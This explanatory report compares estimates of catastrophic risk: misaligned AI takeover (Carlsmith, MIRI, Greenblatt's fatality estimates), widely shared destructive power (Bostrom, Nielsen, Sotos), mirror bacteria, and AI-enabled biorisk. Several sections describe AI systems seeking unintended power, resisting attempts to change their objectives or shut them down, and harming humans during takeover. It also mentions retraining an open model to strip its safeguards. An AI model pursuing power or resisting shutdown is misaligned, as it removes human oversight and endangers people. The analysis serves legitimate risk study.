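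The website example, like some of Christiano's takeovers, is hard to distinguish from gradual disempowerment because there may be no single day on which humans lose control. Carlsmith counts it as misaligned takeover because the systems seek power their designers didn't mean them to have.

### Does multiplying steps understate the risk?

A 5% estimate implies 95% confidence that no such catastrophe will happen by 2070. Rob Bensinger of MIRI called this "an awful lot of confidence" in the comments on Carlsmith's forum post, *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*. He thought the world already looked like one heading for this outcome, and asked what evidence could raise the estimate if the current evidence didn't. He suspected that the estimate was low partly because of the method, since people hesitate to give any step a very high probability and a longer chain therefore tends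 to produce a smaller number. Six steps at 90% each give 53%, and six at 70% give 12%.

Correlation between the steps makes this worse. Suppose alignment is hard in half of all possible worlds and easy in the rest. In the hard worlds, Carlsmith's premises about alignment, damage and disempowerment each have an 80% chance of holding, and in the easy worlds each has a 10% chance. Each premise then holds in 45% of worlds overall. Multiplying 45% by itself three times gives 9%, but the right answer is much higher:

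0.5 × 0.80³ + 0.5 × 0.10³ ≈ 26%

The mistake is using 45% for all three premises, not multiplying them. If the alignment premise is true, the world is probably a hard one, so the chance of major damage should rise to 72%. If major damage also occurs, the chance of disempowerment should rise to 79%. Carlsmith knew about this problem and made each of his figures conditional on the earlier premises. It is hard to judge whether he adjusted them enough, because that requires imagining a world that has already gone badly wrong.

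As a check, Carlsmith repeated the estimate with three broader premises, giving them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He didn't think this proved much because he had grown used to his earlier numbers.

A takeover could also happen when some of the premises are false. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives, or deploy one by accident. Carlsmith told Bensinger that he didn't think such cases made up more than half of the risk. If they made up half, his estimate would double from 5% to 10%, which is still not close to MIRI's view.

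In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, the forecaster Eli Lifland argued that the task is to reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely, rather than to avoid a catastrophe, as Carlsmith frames it. Safety may then depend on several things going right, whereas Carlsmith's framing makes disaster depend on six things going wrong. For illustration, suppose people must solve alignment, get every leading developer to use the solution, and keep it working as systems improve. If each step has an 80% chance of success given the ones before, the chance of reaching safety is 51%.

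One participant in the forum discussion defended Carlsmith's approach, saying that good forecasters often break an event into steps because people tend to overestimate the chance of dramatic events. Listing many fairly plausible routes to disaster can also mislead. So no framing is neutral, and a total that changes greatly when the question is reversed deserves little trust. The probabilities of the individual premises are more useful than their product because they show where two people disagree.

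### Extinction by default, or four layers of safety

MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon. Someone who was certain of feasibility and incentives would need to give the other four premises an average probability of more than 97% to exceed 90% with Carlsmith's method. MIRI reaches its estimate by arguing that the later steps follow almost automatically once people build superintelligence with anything like current methods.

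MIRI argues that AI progress won't stop at human level, because computers are faster than brains, developers can easily give AI systems more hardware, and AI can help to improve AI. It also argues that a system able to finish long and difficult projects must keep pursuing its objective despite obstacles, including people who try to change the objective or shut the system down. Current training, it says, gives developers little control over which objective the system ends up with, and the land, energy and materials that humans need to live would be useful for most objectives. MIRI compares humanity's position to that of crabgrass on a construction site. It wants an international halt to work on superintelligence, starting with the legal and technical means to impose one.

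The chance of takeover depends heavily on how quickly AI moves from human level to far beyond it. MIRI wrote that AI vastly outperforms people at a task as soon as it can do the task at all, or very soon afterwards. The critic on LessWrong answered that this had been false for chess, Go, mathematics, essay writing and programming, and a defender of MIRI's essay agreed that the sentence exaggerated. If roughly human-level systems exist for a few years first, people can use them for safety work. The critic thought that a three-year window would make takeover about a third as likely. Another defender called the stories about how people would use such a window "totally wild" and thought that nobody could predict with much confidence what it would look like. That uncertainty seems a reason to doubt estimates above 90% as well as the optimists' estimates.

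The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the other end and ask how humanity might survive. They describe four layers of safety:

- Scientific obstacles stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying humanity.
- People reliably detect and disable the systems that would destroy humanity.

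Destruction requires all four layers to fail. Each layer faces its own difficulty. For example, investment and talent keep pushing AI forward, and a ban needs cooperation from countries and companies that would each gain by breaking it. The philosophers conclude that anyone who rules out a significant risk of destruction must be unreasonably confident in these layers.

If the four layers are equally reliable, a total risk of 10% requires each to work 44% of the time, and a total risk of 1% requires 68%. If each works only 10% of the time, the risk is 66%. Each layer has to be this reliable in the cases where the earlier layers have failed. A world that couldn't agree on a ban may also neglect monitoring, and ignoring this makes survival look too likely. Suppose each layer fails 80% of the time in careless worlds and 20% in careful ones, and the two kinds are equally common. The risk is then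 21%, but treating the layers as independent gives 6%. Multiplying the probabilities in a list of premises can understate the danger for the same reason.

Cappelen and colleagues also define P(doom) differently from Carlsmith. They look thousands of years ahead. They include AI-assisted terrorism as well as rogue AI, so their figure overlaps with the second pathway. They count humanity as surviving if AI holds political control but leaves people free to run their personal lives. Carlsmith would count most such worlds as catastrophes if the loss of control was permanent and nobody chose it.

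### How many people a takeover would kill

MIRI treats takeover by a misaligned superintelligence and human extinction as practically the same event. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks humanity would often survive a takeover. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he guesses that a takeover by misaligned AI would kill about half of the people alive at the time, on average, and would have about a 25% chance of causing human extinction. He counts people as killed if they are changed against their will into someone very different.

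Greenblatt agrees that AI systems with all the power and no reason to spare humans would kill everyone, most likely as a by-product of industrial growth that boils the oceans or takes the Earth apart for materials. But sparing people would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and use less than a billionth of the resources the systems could eventually reach, so even a very slight preference for human survival might be enough. Such a preference could be left over from training, or other powerful beings, perhaps aliens, might offer the systems something in return for keeping humans alive. He gives an 85% chance that the systems have at least a slight motive of this sort and a 20% chance that it wouldn't be enough, for instance because they are in a hurry or are racing one another. That leaves about a 70% chance that they have such a motive and it is enough.

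After some further adjustments, he estimates that industrial expansion wipes out humanity in 15% of takeovers. An active desire to kill people, or to do something equivalent to them, accounts for another 4%. The takeover itself might also kill everyone, because mass killing could help a weaker AI system win or hold on to power. He gives this a 5% chance in the cases where expansion doesn't cause extinction. Together, these outcomes make up roughly 25% of takeovers. In the other 75%, about 35% of people die, which adds 26 percentage points and brings the expected death toll to about half of humanity.

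A reader who followed the same reasoning put the chance that AI would care about humans even a little at no more than 10% to 15%. The reader argued that most of alignment would have to succeed for a system to genuinely care about people, and that a takeover probably wouldn't happen if it did. This is the main disagreement with Greenblatt, whose estimate requires either that training fails badly enough to allow a takeover but still leaves the AI with some concern for humans, or that outsiders offer the AI something in return for keeping humans alive.

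Greenblatt doesn't think moderate disagreements about the death toll should change what people do, since survivors would still have lost control of the future. But these disagreements do change what a P(doom) figure means. In 2026, Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, put the chance of AI takeover within ten years at about 35%. If Greenblatt's 25% applies to the takeovers Shlegeris has in mind, this implies about a 9% chance of extinction and a 26% chance of a takeover with survivors.

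## Bostrom's and Nielsen's case that widely shared power endangers society

Preventing the AI takeovers that worry Carlsmith and MIRI would still leave people able to misuse obedient AI, which is the second pathway. It might make that danger worse, because reliable AI is more useful to a terrorist than erratic AI.

The best-known version of this worry is about technology in general, not mainly AI. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity doesn't seem to have drawn one yet, which Bostrom puts down to luck. People can't put a ball back once they have drawn it.

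### If nuclear bombs had been easy to make

The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Nuclear bombs turned out to need material that is very hard to produce, and only nine states have them. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery.

Szilard would have wanted to keep this secret, but persuading other physicists to stop publishing would have required telling them why, which would have spread the secret. If a government had banned physics, expelled students would have tried to guess the reason, and scientists abroad would have found the answer anyway. After a few cities had been destroyed, governments might have confiscated glass and batteries and executed people for owning them.

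In a more pessimistic version, law and order breaks down and factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build another bomb. The survivors would still remember that such bombs are possible, so a recovering civilisation would face the same danger again.

### What makes a world vulnerable

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, people will at some point gain abilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This is roughly how the world works now, and it has three features:

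- States can't watch people closely enough to reliably stop an individual or small group from doing something that almost everyone condemns.
- There is no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People and governments have a wide range of motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

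Devastation here means the death of at least 15% of the world's population (about 1.2 billion people today), or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. Bostrom chose a threshold below existential catastrophe because he wanted to know what level of harm would justify drastic changes in policing and government. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

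He sorts vulnerabilities into four types:

| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Easy nuclear bombs |
| 2a | Powerful actors have strong incentives to cause mass destruction | A nuclear first strike that the attacker expects to survive |
| 2b | Huge numbers of people each gain from a slightly harmful act | Global warming several times worse than the real kind |
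| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger, and people use it in good faith | A physics experiment that destroys the planet |

Only Type 1 vulnerabilities depend on power spreading to many people. Type 2a covers war between states, and Type 2b is a coordination failure much like the one behind gradual disempowerment. So someone who thinks there is a 30% chance that the world is vulnerable hasn't assigned 30% to the second pathway, societal collapse from dangerous technology.

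The more destructive a Type 1 technology is, the less easy it has to be to use to threaten civilisation. If five semi-skilled people could build one crude nuclear bomb in a year, most cities would probably survive. If they could make a pathogen in that time instead, a single release might kill billions, because it would spread by itself. Bostrom thinks civilisation would then probably last only a few years, since just one group would need to succeed.

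### Nielsen's argument about obedient AI

Michael Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute, applies this reasoning to artificial superintelligence in *ASI existential risk* (2025). He worries about a "recipe for ruin", a technology that is cheap and easy to make and could end humanity or kill more than 90% of people. This is more extreme than a black ball, which may be expensive and difficult to make. He thinks the debate focuses too much on whether machines will escape control. The power they provide is dangerous whoever wields it, he argues, and people who find rogue AI implausible often dismiss the whole risk.

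He argues that people want AI to understand nature as deeply as possible because such understanding leads to new medicines and materials. The same understanding also reveals dangers. Quantum mechanics helped produce modern electronics and much of molecular biology, but also nuclear weapons. Developers who want only the benefits must train their systems to withhold some of this knowledge.

Nielsen doubts that this will hold. "Understand reality" is a clear goal, whereas people disagree about which truths are too dangerous to share. Armed forces and many open-source developers are unlikely to accept a system that keeps things from them. Safeguards are also easy to remove. He cites work by the biologist Kevin Esvelt and colleagues, who spent a few hundred dollars retraining an openly available model and made it far more helpful to someone seeking a pandemic agent. This is good evidence about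 models that anyone can download and modify, but weaker evidence about models that companies keep on their own servers. The retrained model also may not have been helpful enough for such a person to succeed.

The most contentious claim is that alignment work may increase the danger. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Christiano helped invent, made chatbots polite enough for ChatGPT to become hugely popular, and that success helped set off a race toward superintelligence. Customers want well-behaved AI, so companies will pay for this kind of safety anyway, but they have much less reason to pay for public defences or rules that stop dangerous technologies from spreading. In a postscript from June 2025, Nielsen wrote that many people working on alignment at OpenAI and Anthropic had probably made extinction or something similarly bad more likely, and that he desperately hoped he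 was wrong.

The history of ChatGPT supports the claim that alignment speeds up commercial AI. Whether the overall effect is harmful also depends on how much takeover risk the same work removes, which Nielsen doesn't estimate. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes objected that if one superintelligence ends up in charge of everything, its alignment is what matters. Nielsen replied that alignment is a necessary part of safety but that the market will nearly always supply plenty of it. He is therefore advising on what an additional researcher should work on, not arguing that superintelligence should be left unaligned.

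### The many-actors calculation

Neither Bostrom nor Nielsen estimates how likely such a catastrophe is. John Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, offers a simple way to do it. Sotos, a physician and military officer, imagines E actors who can each end civilisation and who each have the same probability P of doing so in any given year. If they act independently, the chance that civilisation lasts y years is

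(1 − P)^(E × y)

Suppose P is 1 in 100,000. With 1,000 capable actors, the chance of catastrophe in one year is 1 − 0.99999^1,000, or about 1%. More actors or more years make the exponent larger:

| Capable actors | Chance within one year | Chance within thirty years | Time until the chance reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 26% | 69 years |
| 10,000 | 9.5% | 95% | 7 years |
| 100,000 | 63% | over 99.9% | 8 months |

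(A thousand actors give about 9.5% over ten years, close to Christiano's 9% for mass death without a takeover, though his figure includes war between states.)

Both inputs are very uncertain. Sotos estimated how many people might be able to exploit some future genetic technique by counting those who had published at least five papers on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015, which came to about 180,000. If all of them could end civilisation today and each had a 1 in 100,000 chance of doing so each year, the annual risk would be 83%. Civilisation has not ended, so either very few of them could end it or they are much less inclined to than the example assumes.

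The formula also wrongly treats the actors as independent. A hundred scientists in one cult are closer to one actor than to a hundred, and any of them might go to the police. A failed attack could prompt a crackdown that lowers every actor's chances of success. It could also inspire imitators, which matters most for weapons like the easy nuclear bomb, where devastation takes many separate attacks.

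Uncertainty about the technology itself matters even more, because it affects all the actors at once. Suppose there is a 90% chance that no recipe for ruin exists, and a 10% chance that one does and gives each actor a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing catastrophe. The average chance per actor is still 1 in 100,000 per year, but 100,000 actors now produce a 10% risk in the first year instead of 63%, and 1,000 actors produce a 9.5% risk over thirty years instead of 26%. The table is therefore a reasonable guide if the technology is known to work, but too pessimistic if nobody knows whether it can exist.

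Sotos (2021) used the same method in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* to argue that people using specialised software deserve more attention than a hostile superintelligence. If 3,000 biologists each have a one-in-a-million annual chance of ending civilisation, it has even odds of lasting 231 years. Adding a superintelligence with the same annual chance shortens that by only 28 days.

But this assumes that a superintelligence is no more dangerous than one biologist. When Sotos gives it a 5% annual chance instead, it is as dangerous as 50,000 biologists. Alongside his original 3,000 biologists, it would account for about 94% of the annual risk. He answers that a world with 50,000 capable people is closer and more likely than software with the goal of killing everyone. His ranking therefore depends on a forecast of how many people will become capable, and obedient AI could raise that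 number.

### How shared power could pull society apart

Society could also break apart without any one group having the means to end civilisation. People who want to do large-scale harm have usually needed many helpers. Sotos points out that Stalin could kill a million people in 1937 and 1938 because he controlled the Soviet security apparatus, and couldn't have done it from Switzerland. Each of those helpers might have refused an order or leaked a plan. A small group whose machines did its planning, production and fighting would need far fewer helpers. It would also depend less on the wider society for income and protection, so it would have less reason to pay taxes or obey courts.

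States keep order partly because nobody inside their borders can match their force. If many groups could, governments could less credibly promise protection, and even peaceful groups would have reason to arm themselves in case their neighbours did. Fear can start a fight that nobody wants, as in Bostrom's first-strike example, where each superpower might attack because whichever waited would be destroyed. Nielsen adds that very few people want to end the world but many want power over others, so ordinary rivalry might be enough to drive an arms race. Vitalik Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, expects a period of "war of all against all" where defence is hard, followed eventually by rule by the strongest.

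Governments would probably respond with surveillance before things got that far. Bostrom describes an extreme version, the "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI analyzes the recordings and alerts human officers to anything suspicious. The system would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. He thinks some Type 1 vulnerabilities might require such a system, and that governments might have to build it in advance because they could have only days or hours of warning before an attack.

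He doesn't claim that the benefits outweigh the dangers. A system that could stop any forbidden act would help a despot prevent rebellion, and a world government that fell under a harmful ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. Stronger control at home might also make wars between states worse. Preventing collapse this way could lead to permanent tyranny, which would belong with Christiano's "other failures". Some of the probability would then move from collapse to another part of P(doom) and still count toward the total.

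### The cryptography findings of December 2026

Two AI companies faced a mild form of Szilard's problem. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies reported them to the US government, restricted access to the findings, and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They said there was no immediate threat to the public.

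Anthropic had been more open about earlier findings. In *discovering cryptographic weaknesses*, it described AI-assisted attacks on a proposed digital signature scheme and a simplified version of a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use.

The December case supports Nielsen's point that systems good at finding truths will find dangerous ones. It also suggests that secrecy only delays the danger, since two labs made such discoveries separately, and Anthropic and OpenAI noted that American labs aren't the only ones doing research. The statement named no algorithm, but even a careful warning lets attackers know there is something to look for.

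In other ways this was an unusually easy case. Replacement encryption standards based on different mathematics already exist, and both companies plan to finish moving their own systems to them in the first half of 2027. A biological threat would be harder to defend against because nobody could replace the human immune system that quickly.

Restricting the knowledge also concentrates it. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) describes it as becoming the private holding of two labs and the officials they consult. In a notice, the US National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information, but in a joint statement with two other federal bodies, it reported no immediate and widespread threat. Both could be true if the danger is serious but not yet urgent, though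 the public has too little information to check.

### Whether attack will outrun defence

Defenders will have AI too. In August 2026, companies including OpenAI and Anthropic signed a letter saying that AI was already helping defenders fix weaknesses that had built up over years, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026). They called this a "defenders' window" and predicted more frequent and more complicated AI-driven attacks in the following months. Defenders probably benefit most in software, because they can copy a repair to millions of machines, whereas improving the air in millions of buildings takes much longer.

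Nielsen compares the problem to fire, which costs almost nothing to start and can do enormous damage. In 2014, Americans spent about $273 billion on fire protection and lost another $55 billion to fires. He takes this as a warning about what a more destructive technology would do. But it also shows a society living with a cheap and dangerous technology, with protection and losses together equal to about 1.9% of its economic output.

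Another reply is that attackers need materials and tacit skill, which people learn through practice and can't easily get from written instructions. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some with scientific training, and its leaders tried to bring about the apocalypse. Its chemical and biological attacks killed dozens of people, far fewer than it hoped. But Nielsen concludes that such groups have mostly lacked competence, which AI may supply. The cult's failure is reassuring only if AI can neither teach practical skills nor do the laboratory work itself, or if suppliers and police can still keep attackers from getting the materials they need.

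Very few people want mass death. Scientists also normally train for years among colleagues who may notice if something is wrong, though AI that made the training unnecessary would remove that check. Bostrom guesses that even halving the "apocalyptic residual", the people who would cause such destruction, would cut Type 1 risk by only 5% or 10%. Devastating civilisation with a new weapon might take one attacker or thousands, and halving the number of attackers helps only if the number needed falls between the new total and the old one. If the plausible range for the number needed covers three to six powers of ten, the chance of that is about 5% to 10%.

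The many-actors formula shows a similar pattern. With 1,000 capable actors, halving their number nearly halves the thirty-year risk, from 26% to 14%. With 10,000, it cuts the risk by less than a fifth, from 95% to 78%, and with 100,000 it makes almost no difference. Screening people who work with dangerous technology is therefore most useful while few people have access to it.

Some people doubt that the world is vulnerable. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, is sceptical that mass destruction is becoming easier and warns against relying too heavily on governance. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, calls the rival view the "Friendly World Hypothesis". It holds that technology is extremely unlikely to make the end of civilisation almost inevitable, even without much stronger policing or global governance. Nielsen implicitly believed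 this for most of his life. Past experience is a poor guide here. Admiral William Leahy, for example, was an explosives expert and one of President Truman's most senior military advisers, yet he was sure that the atomic bomb would never go off.

### Buterin's case for defensive technology

Buterin wants to make defence easier without giving more power to a central authority. He calls this "d/acc", for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. He imagines a pandemic in 2042 that could have been five times worse than Covid. Buildings already filter their air, and people carry pocket testers that detect the virus. About 60% of people wear a mask when the tester beeps and stay at home if they are infected, which is enough to end the outbreak. Nobody has to find the culprit or monitor the whole population. In the formula, good defences lower E, because people whose attacks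 would fail no longer count as capable.

Someone has to pay for all this. Clean air in a school, for example, also protects people who didn't pay for it, so markets provide too little of it. Nielsen thinks both Buterin and Bostrom leave this problem unsolved, and suggests looking into a tax on dangerous AI, similar to a carbon tax.

The objection Buterin found most compelling was that superintelligence might be only a few years away, which would leave no time to rebuild the world's defences. His first answer is legal liability for those who use, deploy or develop AI, and perhaps for owners of equipment that an AI hijacks. If that weren't enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips could stop working unless three international bodies approved their use every week. The bodies couldn't single out particular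 users, since each approval would cover every chip, but they would still hold a great deal of the central power he set out to avoid.

Governments also tend to exempt their own armed forces from safety rules, and Buterin considers militaries the most likely source of a superintelligence disaster. Even a complete set of defences might not be enough, because some weapons may keep their advantage however much defensive technology improves. Bostrom argues that developing defences first can't solve the problem of such weapons on its own. It would give people more time to prepare, but the danger would last as long as anyone could build the weapon.

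## Mirror bacteria and other dangers that copy themselves

A pathogen copies itself using whatever it infects, whereas a bomb does its damage once and someone has to build the next one. Once a pathogen is spreading, the size of the disaster depends on the pathogen and its surroundings, and hardly at all on the attacker's resources. *The AI Risk Spectrum* puts AI-enabled biological weapons in a class of their own for this reason, and because the costs are so lopsided.

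### Ninety doublings

A bacterium weighs roughly a trillionth of a gram. To reach a billion tonnes, more than twice the weight of all living people, its descendants would have to multiply that mass by 10²⁷:

log₂(10²⁷) = 27 × log₂(10) ≈ 90 doublings

The damage an attacker can do with bombs is roughly proportional to how many they have, but someone who starts with a tenth as much of a replicator needs only three or four more doublings to reach the same amount. Even starting with a kilogram of bacteria, a million billion times the weight of a single bacterium, saves only 50 doublings over starting with one.

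| Time to double | From one bacterium to a billion tonnes | Time saved by starting with a kilogram |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 4 days | 2 days |
| 1 day | 3 months | 50 days |
| 30 days | 7 years | 4 years |

No real population keeps doubling indefinitely. Some ordinary bacteria can double every twenty minutes in a rich broth. At that rate, a single cell would grow to a billion tonnes of bacteria in thirty hours, but food runs out first. Predators and viruses also kill bacteria in the wild, immune systems kill them inside a host, and people respond with drugs and quarantines. Distance slows their spread too. If a colony can grow only at its edge, its area increases with the square of time, which is far slower than doubling. Wind, water or animals can speed this up by carrying bacteria ahead to start new colonies.

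What matters is the gap between growth and losses. If a population grows at rate b and dies at rate d, its size after time t is

N(t) = N(0) × e^((b − d) × t)

The worry about mirror bacteria is that they might be poor at finding food but so hard to kill that they spread anyway. To illustrate with invented rates, suppose an ordinary soil bacterium grows at a rate of 1 per day and predators remove it at the same rate, so its numbers stay level. A mirror bacterium finds little to eat and grows at only 0.3 per day, but almost nothing can kill it, so its losses are 0.1 per day. Its population would double every three and a half days and, if nothing else changed, reach a billion tonnes in about ten months. If its losses were 0.3 per day, it would never spread.

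### What a reversed organism would escape

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand, a property called chirality. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues explain in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (2024) that all known life makes its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed building blocks. A mirror bacterium would have all of these reversed. Its parts would still fit one another, so with suitable food it would work as well as the original. Evolution can't produce one, because it proceeds in small steps and would have to reverse everything at once, and nobody has made one in a laboratory.

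The immune system recognises invaders largely by shape. Ornes (2026) reports in *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* that Timothy Hand, an immunologist at the University of Pittsburgh, wasn't worried at first, because mammals can make antibodies against practically any shape. He changed his mind when he looked at the steps that come before antibodies. The cells that detect invaders use receptors that are themselves chiral. If those cells don't detect a mirror bacterium, the later defences may barely start. Experiments offer some support for this concern, showing that mirror proteins resist being cut into the fragments that immune cells display to one another and don't reliably trigger antibodies.

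Ordinary bacteria constantly get into the body through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and the immune system clears them. Mirror bacteria might keep growing instead. They wouldn't need the specialised adaptations that most germs use to infect a particular host, so one strain might infect people, livestock and crops.

Outdoors, mirror bacteria would be immune to the viruses that infect ordinary bacteria. Many predators might be unable to eat them, and most of the antibiotics that rival microbes produce might not work on them. Their main limitation is food, since many nutrients are chiral too and would have the wrong handedness for them. But many common bacteria can live on simple molecules that have no handedness, and Adamala and colleagues think nature contains enough of these to sustain mirror bacteria, including inside potential hosts.

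### The warning of December 2024

Some of the people who raised the alarm had wanted to build mirror bacteria. In 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest exciting projects for the US National Science Foundation, and mirror bacteria were a favourite. John Glass, who attended, later recalled that no immunologist or infectious disease specialist had been in the room. Meanwhile, Kevin Esvelt, the biologist whose work on retrained models Nielsen cites, was reading about the dangers. In 2022 he took his concerns to the Stanford microbiologist David Relman, hoping to hear that he had missed something. Relman raised the concerns with other specialists, who didn't reassure him. A growing group then spent months trying to refute the idea that mirror cells would threaten humanity's existence.

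In *Science*, 38 scientists, most of whom had begun as sceptics, concluded that they couldn't rule out a mirror bacterium that invades many ecosystems and causes lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. A strain with a narrower range could still do irreversible harm. The accompanying 299-page technical report adds an indirect route to disaster, in which the loss of a few "keystone species" disrupts the ecosystems that depend on them.

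Medicines might protect some people, but nobody could treat every forest and field while the bacteria kept evolving. According to the technical report, which Hanks quotes in the online magazine The Debrief, even releasing mirror versions of the viruses that attack bacteria would have "little realistic prospect of averting these large and irreversible harms". The scientists also distrusted built-in safeguards, such as making the bacteria depend on a nutrient that doesn't exist in nature, because evolution or human error could defeat them and somebody else could make the bacteria without them.

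They recommended that nobody create mirror organisms, even with safeguards, unless compelling evidence shows that the danger is much smaller than they fear. They didn't ask for new limits on most work with individual mirror molecules, which can't reproduce and may be useful as longer-lasting drugs.

Researchers estimate that a mirror microbe would take ten to thirty years and about half a billion dollars to develop, according to The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth*. So for now this isn't a weapon for a lone attacker. A well-funded laboratory acting from curiosity could get there first, which would make mirror life a Type 0 vulnerability in Bostrom's scheme, a hidden danger that people create in good faith. It would move toward Type 1 as the cost fell. (The estimate also presumably assumes something like the usual pace of research, which AI could change.)

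### How strong the evidence is

Some parts of the case are much better supported than others. Adamala and colleagues say without qualification that natural viruses couldn't infect mirror bacteria, but only that other predators "may" be unable to eat them. The claim that the bacteria would spread worldwide is the most speculative, because it extrapolates from experiments on single molecules to whole ecosystems.

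Some critics, Ornes reports, object that our immune defences can identify glycans, a family of sugar chains, in either orientation. Both orientations occur in nature, and some germs carry glycans. This shows that reversed handedness doesn't make a molecule invisible to the immune system, but the body might still miss an organism in which everything was reversed, or notice it too late.

Some of this can be tested without making anything dangerous. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports computer simulations suggesting that few existing antibiotics would work, and describes the evidence on immune evasion as less certain. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy institute, told Ireland that a laboratory with funding could check it fairly easily. Participants at a September 2025 workshop, summarised in the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology*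 (2026), said it was unknown how quickly an immune system would respond, whether mirror organisms could survive in natural environments, and whether anything would eat them. These are mostly questions about d in the formula above, and nobody has measured d.

Andy Ellington, a synthetic biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, doubts that mirror organisms will exist soon or would be dangerous if they did. He ranks them at "about position 382" among threats to humanity, though he wants more research. Esvelt answers that nobody has seriously challenged the central hypothesis and that modest economic gains could not justify the risk.

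Esvelt has the stronger argument on policy. The benefits are small, since chemists can make the useful molecules in other ways, so even a 1% chance of global disaster would be reason enough not to build the organism. But we can't derive P(doom) from that argument. Suppose someone estimates a 20% chance that the organism is created this century, a 50% chance that it is released if it exists, and a 20% chance that it spreads globally after a release. Multiplying these gives a 2% chance of global spread, which doesn't account for whether anyone would survive. Each of the three estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of five.

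### What official bodies have said

UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium. Participants at a 2025 conference at Asilomar, where geneticists agreed to limit their own research in 1975, signed a statement against creating mirror life unless future research convincingly shows that it wouldn't pose severe risks. The World Health Organization wrote in *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) that mirror life could plausibly cause catastrophic harm and that protecting every affected species would probably be impossible. A month later, *Mirror Life*, by the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, called the risks of mirror molecules low and those of self-replicating mirror life "extraordinarily high". The board wants governments to agree on red lines well before anyone can make self-replicating mirror life.

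In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) warn against waiting for a first case, because the first successful experiment might also be the moment when containment becomes impossible. They advise the United States to work with China and to commit to never making mirror life, even if it suspects another country of trying. They also think secrecy would be unworkable and destabilising, because the materials and skills are already spread around the world.

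These statements are less independent than they might seem, because most of the official concern traces back to one analysis. WHO's account largely follows the *Science* article. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which some of the article's authors helped to found, asked the National Academies to hold their workshop. The fund also provides the secretariat for a group drafting policy recommendations, according to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group* page. These connections don't make the warning wrong.

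Researchers disagree about where mirror-life research should stop. Kate Adamala, the article's first author, would stop at mirror ribosomes, reversed versions of the structures cells use to make proteins. Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China replies that mirror ribosomes could produce useful medicines and are still far from a living organism. As of February 2026, no major scientific body had imposed a moratorium even on work aimed directly at mirror life. This disappointed Fady, who called such a moratorium "a simple ask".

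In November, Nield (2026) reported in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* that scientists may now be able to detect mirror organisms. Detection would help most with a small release that people could still contain.

### Engineered pandemics and AI

Engineered viruses are a more immediate danger than mirror bacteria, but a more limited one. A human virus can copy itself only inside people, so it runs short of hosts as they die, become immune or avoid one another. If each infected person would at first infect three others, the outbreak starts to shrink once two thirds of the population is immune. An attacker might design around some of these limits, but the virus would still need people to infect, whereas mirror bacteria could grow in soil.

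For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, published in July 2025, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with over 100,000 deaths in 2028. They gave estimates under several assumptions about large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. The last column below is this report's extension of their annual figures to ten years, assuming the same risk each year.

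| Assumption | Median annual risk | Over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% | 3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments | 1.5% | 14% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% | 12% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% | 4% |

The safeguards were closed model weights, protections against tricking AI models into giving forbidden help, and a legal duty on companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. Together they removed about nine tenths of the increase. This is encouraging, but the figure is a judgement about what would work, and it assumes that equally capable models aren't free to download.

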